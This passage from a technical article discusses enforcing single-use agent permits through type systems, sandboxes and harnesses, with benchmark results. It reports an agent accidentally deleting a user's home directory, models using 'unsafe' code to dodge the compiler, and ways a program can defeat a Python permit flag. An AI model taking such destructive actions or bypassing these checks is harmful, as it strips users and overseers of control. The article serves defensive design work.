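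Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux gives no figures, so the cases don't show how much safer sandboxed agents are, but a sandbox that protected the home directory would have blocked this mistake.

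A sandbox doesn't count uses, and its network rules are coarse. If it allows connections to Railway, it can't easily distinguish a request that adds a domain from one that deletes a volume. The harness should therefore keep the access keys outside the sandbox and make such requests itself when the agent's code hands it a permit. Odersky and colleagues use the term "capability completeness" for the general requirement that capabilities govern every effect that matters for safety, except those the system can contain at run time.

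With permits, the sandbox blocks direct deletions and payments, so the agent can make them only by calling functions that require a permit. Tools like `sbt` still have to write files, but they can work on a scratch copy of the project. The harness can then require a permit for each original file the agent wants to replace with its new version, which also covers overwriting.

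## Whether models can write code that passes, and in which languages

A strict type checker is useful only if models can write programs that pass it. Each rejection requires another call to the model, and the task fails if the model runs out of attempts. A model might also solve problems less well in an unfamiliar language, even when its programs pass.

### Typed programs against ordinary tool calls

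Odersky and colleagues measured this drawback by running the same models on the same tasks, once with ordinary tool calls and once with typed Scala programs in TACIT. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online retailer. Each model tried every task 10 times and saw no solved examples.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with tool calls | Solved with typed Scala | Scala snippets that needed a retry |
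|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% |
| | retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% |
| | retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% |
| | retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% |

Typed Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and to tool results that arrive as typed records rather than raw text, both of which almost any typed language would offer.

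MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse with TACIT on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub. It fixed 41.7 percent of them with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five issues. Odersky and colleagues suspect that this work relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

When a snippet failed to compile, the model usually fixed it in one or two attempts. Some recurring errors had nothing to do with safety. In Scala's formatted text, for example, a dollar sign introduces a variable, so printing a price requires two dollar signs, and models often wrote only one. Other errors involved capabilities. One program, for example, would have returned a list of file handles from the block in which they were valid.

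These figures are for capability types, which don't limit how often a program uses a capability. The retail tasks do include operations with such a limit. According to the descriptions the model receives, it may change the items in a pending order only once and exchange the items in a delivered order only once. But the types don't express this:

```
modifyPendingOrderItems(orderId: String, itemIds: List[String],
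    newItemIds: List[String], paymentMethodId: String): String
```

The type checker accepts a program that calls this function twice for the same order, so the retry rates in the table don't include these errors.

### A language with single-use streams

Closer evidence comes from *Adaptive Self-improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), in which models wrote programs in STeP, a research language for a proposed kind of AI chip. A STeP program connects operations through streams of data. Because a stream works like a queue, at most one operation may consume it, which is an affine rule. The language was also new to the models, since the only public description was a three-page workshop paper without code examples.

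Zhang and colleagues found the rule hard for models because it depends on the whole program, while a model writes from beginning to end. This simplified program breaks the rule in its last line, which uses `E1` for the second time:

```
E2 = partition(E0, E1)
E3 = run_experts(E2)
E4 = merge(E3, E1)
```

The correction belongs at the top, before the first use:

```
E1a, E1b = copy(E1)
E2 = partition(E0, E1a)
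E3 = run_experts(E2)
E4 = merge(E3, E1b)
```

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second agent, the guardian, which reads the finished program and inserts any missing copies. They tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which made 64 attempts at each of 26 tasks. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt was correct:

| Tasks | Solved without guardian | Solved with guardian | Correct attempts without guardian | Correct attempts with guardian |
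|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 that use a stream more than once | 6 | 11 | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| 14 that use each stream once | 10 | 11 | 41.5% | 41.5% |

The guardian doubled the success rate where the affine rule mattered. It may also have broken some correct programs, because the share of correct attempts fell from 68.5 to 66.3 percent in one group of tasks without reuse.

Examples also helped when Zhang and colleagues let the system learn from its own earlier correct programs, and the best version solved 96 percent of the tasks. The choice of model made a large difference too. In a comparison of six models, the share of tasks solved ranged from 11.5 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 88.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are much stronger, and many plan at length before writing code, so they may not need a guardian.

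The guardian's method of inserting a copy wouldn't work for permits, because a program can't copy a permit. If the retry program uses `p` twice, the model has to drop the second payment. This is a smaller change than inserting a copy, but the program can no longer do everything in the original plan.

### Ownership errors in Rust

Recent figures on the errors models make in Rust don't show how often a model would reuse a permit. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) reports that arguments of the wrong type made up 43.4 percent of the errors in model-written Rust, about the same share as in Java and twice the share in C or C++. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026), which tested tools that translate C programs into Rust, also found that type mismatches were the most common error. Passing `pay` a file name instead of a permit would be this kind of mistake, but the retry program passes a value of the right type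 that it has already used.

Two other works on translating C emphasize ownership more. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) argues that strong models now write correct Rust syntax reliably, so most of the remaining errors come from ownership and borrowing rules. According to *AdaTrans* (2026), models reproduce common local patterns well but struggle with ownership because its rules connect distant parts of a program.

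Translating C to Rust is a hard test of whether a model can write code that passes. A C program can keep any number of pointers to the same data, and the translator has to reorganize the program until Rust accepts it. An agent program that deletes a file and pays a supplier has little to reorganize, so it would probably be rejected less often. A long program with several permits and sub-agents could run into the same difficulty.

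*AdaTrans* also reports that when the compiler rejects their code, models often resort to `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers, which avoid the error by bypassing the protection. A program could copy a permit this way. If the harness bans `unsafe` code, the attempt only produces another error message.

The results for Rust may not carry over to other languages with linear or affine types. An agent program for the Rust permit interface looks like ordinary Rust and needs no special notation. In Linear Haskell or Idris 2, the model would also have to dispose of unused permits on every path, and it has probably seen much less code in those languages. However, Odersky and colleagues found that models could use Scala's capture checking, which is experimental and rare in training data, because the annotations are light and the patterns repetitive. They are more doubtful about designing a new language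 for agents, since models need human-written examples to learn from.

### How an error message helps, and when it misleads

A clear error message, like Rust's for the reused permit, gives the model a good start on a repair. With repeated feedback, models can fix even programs with many errors. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* reports a 94 percent improvement within four rounds of feedback for one translation tool.

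The feedback arrives only after the model has finished writing. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early mistake can lead to others, so the model may receive a long list of errors that is hard to sort out. This is less of a problem for agent programs, which are often short.

A compiler error message may also be too terse for the model to work out the fix. Rust has about 500 official error codes, some for complicated faults. The translation tool in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* therefore keeps worked examples sorted by error code. When a program fails to compile, the tool looks up the error code and shows the model a similar faulty program with its correction.

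Permits would need their own examples, because a common way to satisfy Rust's ownership rules is to copy the value. In a typical case from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, a function keeps a reference to a message's header and then removes the header from the message. The corrected version copies the header first. If a model tried to clone a permit this way, it would get a second error. A harness could prevent this by giving the model an example in which the program stops after a timeout and reports that the payment is unresolved.

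### Blocking the second payment as the model writes

Type-constrained decoding tries to prevent type errors instead of repairing them. As the model generates a program in small pieces, the decoding software checks each piece before adding it and blocks any that would make it impossible to complete a valid program.

In principle, a decoder could enforce use counts by keeping a set of unused permits, as a checker that goes through code in order already does. For linear types, the decoder would also have to prevent the program from ending while a permit was unused. Without a `discard` function, this rule would be dangerous, because the model might be able to finish the program only by making an unplanned payment.

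The work is much harder in a full language like Rust. A decoder has to judge unfinished programs, which ordinary compilers can't do, so its developers would have to rebuild much of the compiler. Rust's compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues know of no decoder for Rust, and they report that existing decoders enforce only syntax or a limited part of a type system. A decoder also needs the probabilities from which the model picks each piece of text, and companies that offer their models only through an online interface generally don't provide enough access to them.

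Even a perfect decoder could lead the model astray. Suppose the model has written this much of the retry program:

```
if !pay(p, supplier, 500) {
    pay(p
```

The decoder has to allow the last `p`, because it could be the first letter of `panic!`, a command that stops the program with an error. Rust accepts `panic!()` in place of a value of any type, including a permit. The decoder then blocks the comma that would normally follow the `p`. The model receives no explanation and can't revise what it has written, so it may continue with `pay(panic!(), supplier, 500)`. The finished program passes the type checker and never pays twice, but it crashes whenever the first payment times out.

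Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose a method that checks unfinished code but still explains the error. Their software fills the gaps in the code with placeholders, closes any open brackets and runs the ordinary Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can go back and correct the code. In the retry program, the software could report the second use of `p` as soon as the model had written `pay(p,` on the second line.

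The software mustn't complain too early. Suppose the model is halfway through a loop:

```
for file in old_logs {
    delete(d, file);
```

Rust would reject this loop if it ended here, but the next line might be `break`, which would make it valid. The software therefore ends the unfinished loop with a placeholder that prevents a second iteration, and the compiler applies the full rule once the model has closed the loop.

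For a small language modeled on Rust, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved that their method never rejects an unfinished program that the model could still complete correctly. They also tested a version for Rust itself with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex. The models translated C libraries and wrote programs for recently changed Rust libraries. In most combinations of model and task, early feedback led to fewer compiler errors and more correct programs than feedback at the end. The method also works with models available only through an online interface.

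### What Python can and can't enforce

Most agent frameworks are in Python, which has no affine types. After the line `q = p`, a Python program has two names for the same permit and can use either any number of times. Khan surveyed 21 projects, none of them in Rust, and estimates that Python frameworks account for seven or eight of every ten incidents in the catalogue. Rust frameworks such as Rig and AutoAgents are a small minority.

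But the framework and the agent program don't have to be in the same language. TACIT runs as a separate server, and unmodified agents such as Claude Code and Copilot can connect to it. Only the snippets they send have to be in Scala. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of code, and the airline and retail tasks each needed a few hundred more to describe their tools. A Python framework could use a Rust harness for permits in the same way. This wouldn't help with Khan's budgets, because the framework's own code spends them.

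For frameworks that stay in Python, Khan wrote a Python version of the budget library. It marks each budget with a flag, `_consumed`, and checks the flag as the program runs. Applied to permits, the idea looks like this:

```
def pay(permit, to, amount):
    if permit._consumed:
        raise PermitAlreadyUsed()
    permit._consumed = True
    return bank.send(to, amount)
```

With this function, the retry program can't pay twice, but the error appears only when the program tries to.

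The flag is also easy to get around in a simple version like this one. The underscore in `_consumed` only asks other programmers to leave the flag alone, so a program can set it back to `False`. It can also copy the permit before using it:

```
q = copy.copy(p)
pay(p, supplier, 500)
pay(q, supplier, 500)
```

Each copy has its own flag, so both payments go through. The harness can prevent this by keeping the flag outside the agent program, but then a ledger, rather than a type, enforces single use.

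Khan's Python version also includes a narrow proof-of-concept plugin for Mypy, which checks Python's optional type annotations before a program runs. Khan recommends the plugin and the flag as an extra layer of defense, not a replacement for Rust's checks, and thinks full enforcement would take a much more mature plugin. Such a plugin would have to follow a permit through every new name, list and function call, even though Python programs can change almost anything about themselves as they run.

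### Agents that never write a program

A type checker has little to do if the agent requests one operation at a time. Each request amounts to a program with a single line:

```
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

This line is correct by itself, and so is the identical line the model sends after a timeout. The harness could record that `p` has been used and refuse the second request, but that would count uses at run time. It couldn't warn the model before the first payment, because the second request wouldn't exist yet.

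TACIT's sessions fall between single calls and whole programs. A session keeps its variables from one snippet to the next, and the compiler checks each new snippet against them. With affine permits, a session could also track which permits earlier snippets had consumed. The compiler would then catch a repeated payment before the snippet containing it ran, whether the first payment was in that snippet or an earlier one.

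The checker can verify even less about shell commands, because it treats them only as text. For it to check a coding agent's work, the harness has to replace direct shell access with typed functions for handling files and running permitted commands. TACIT did this in the SWE-bench Lite comparison, where MiniMax M2.5 fixed five fewer of the 300 issues.
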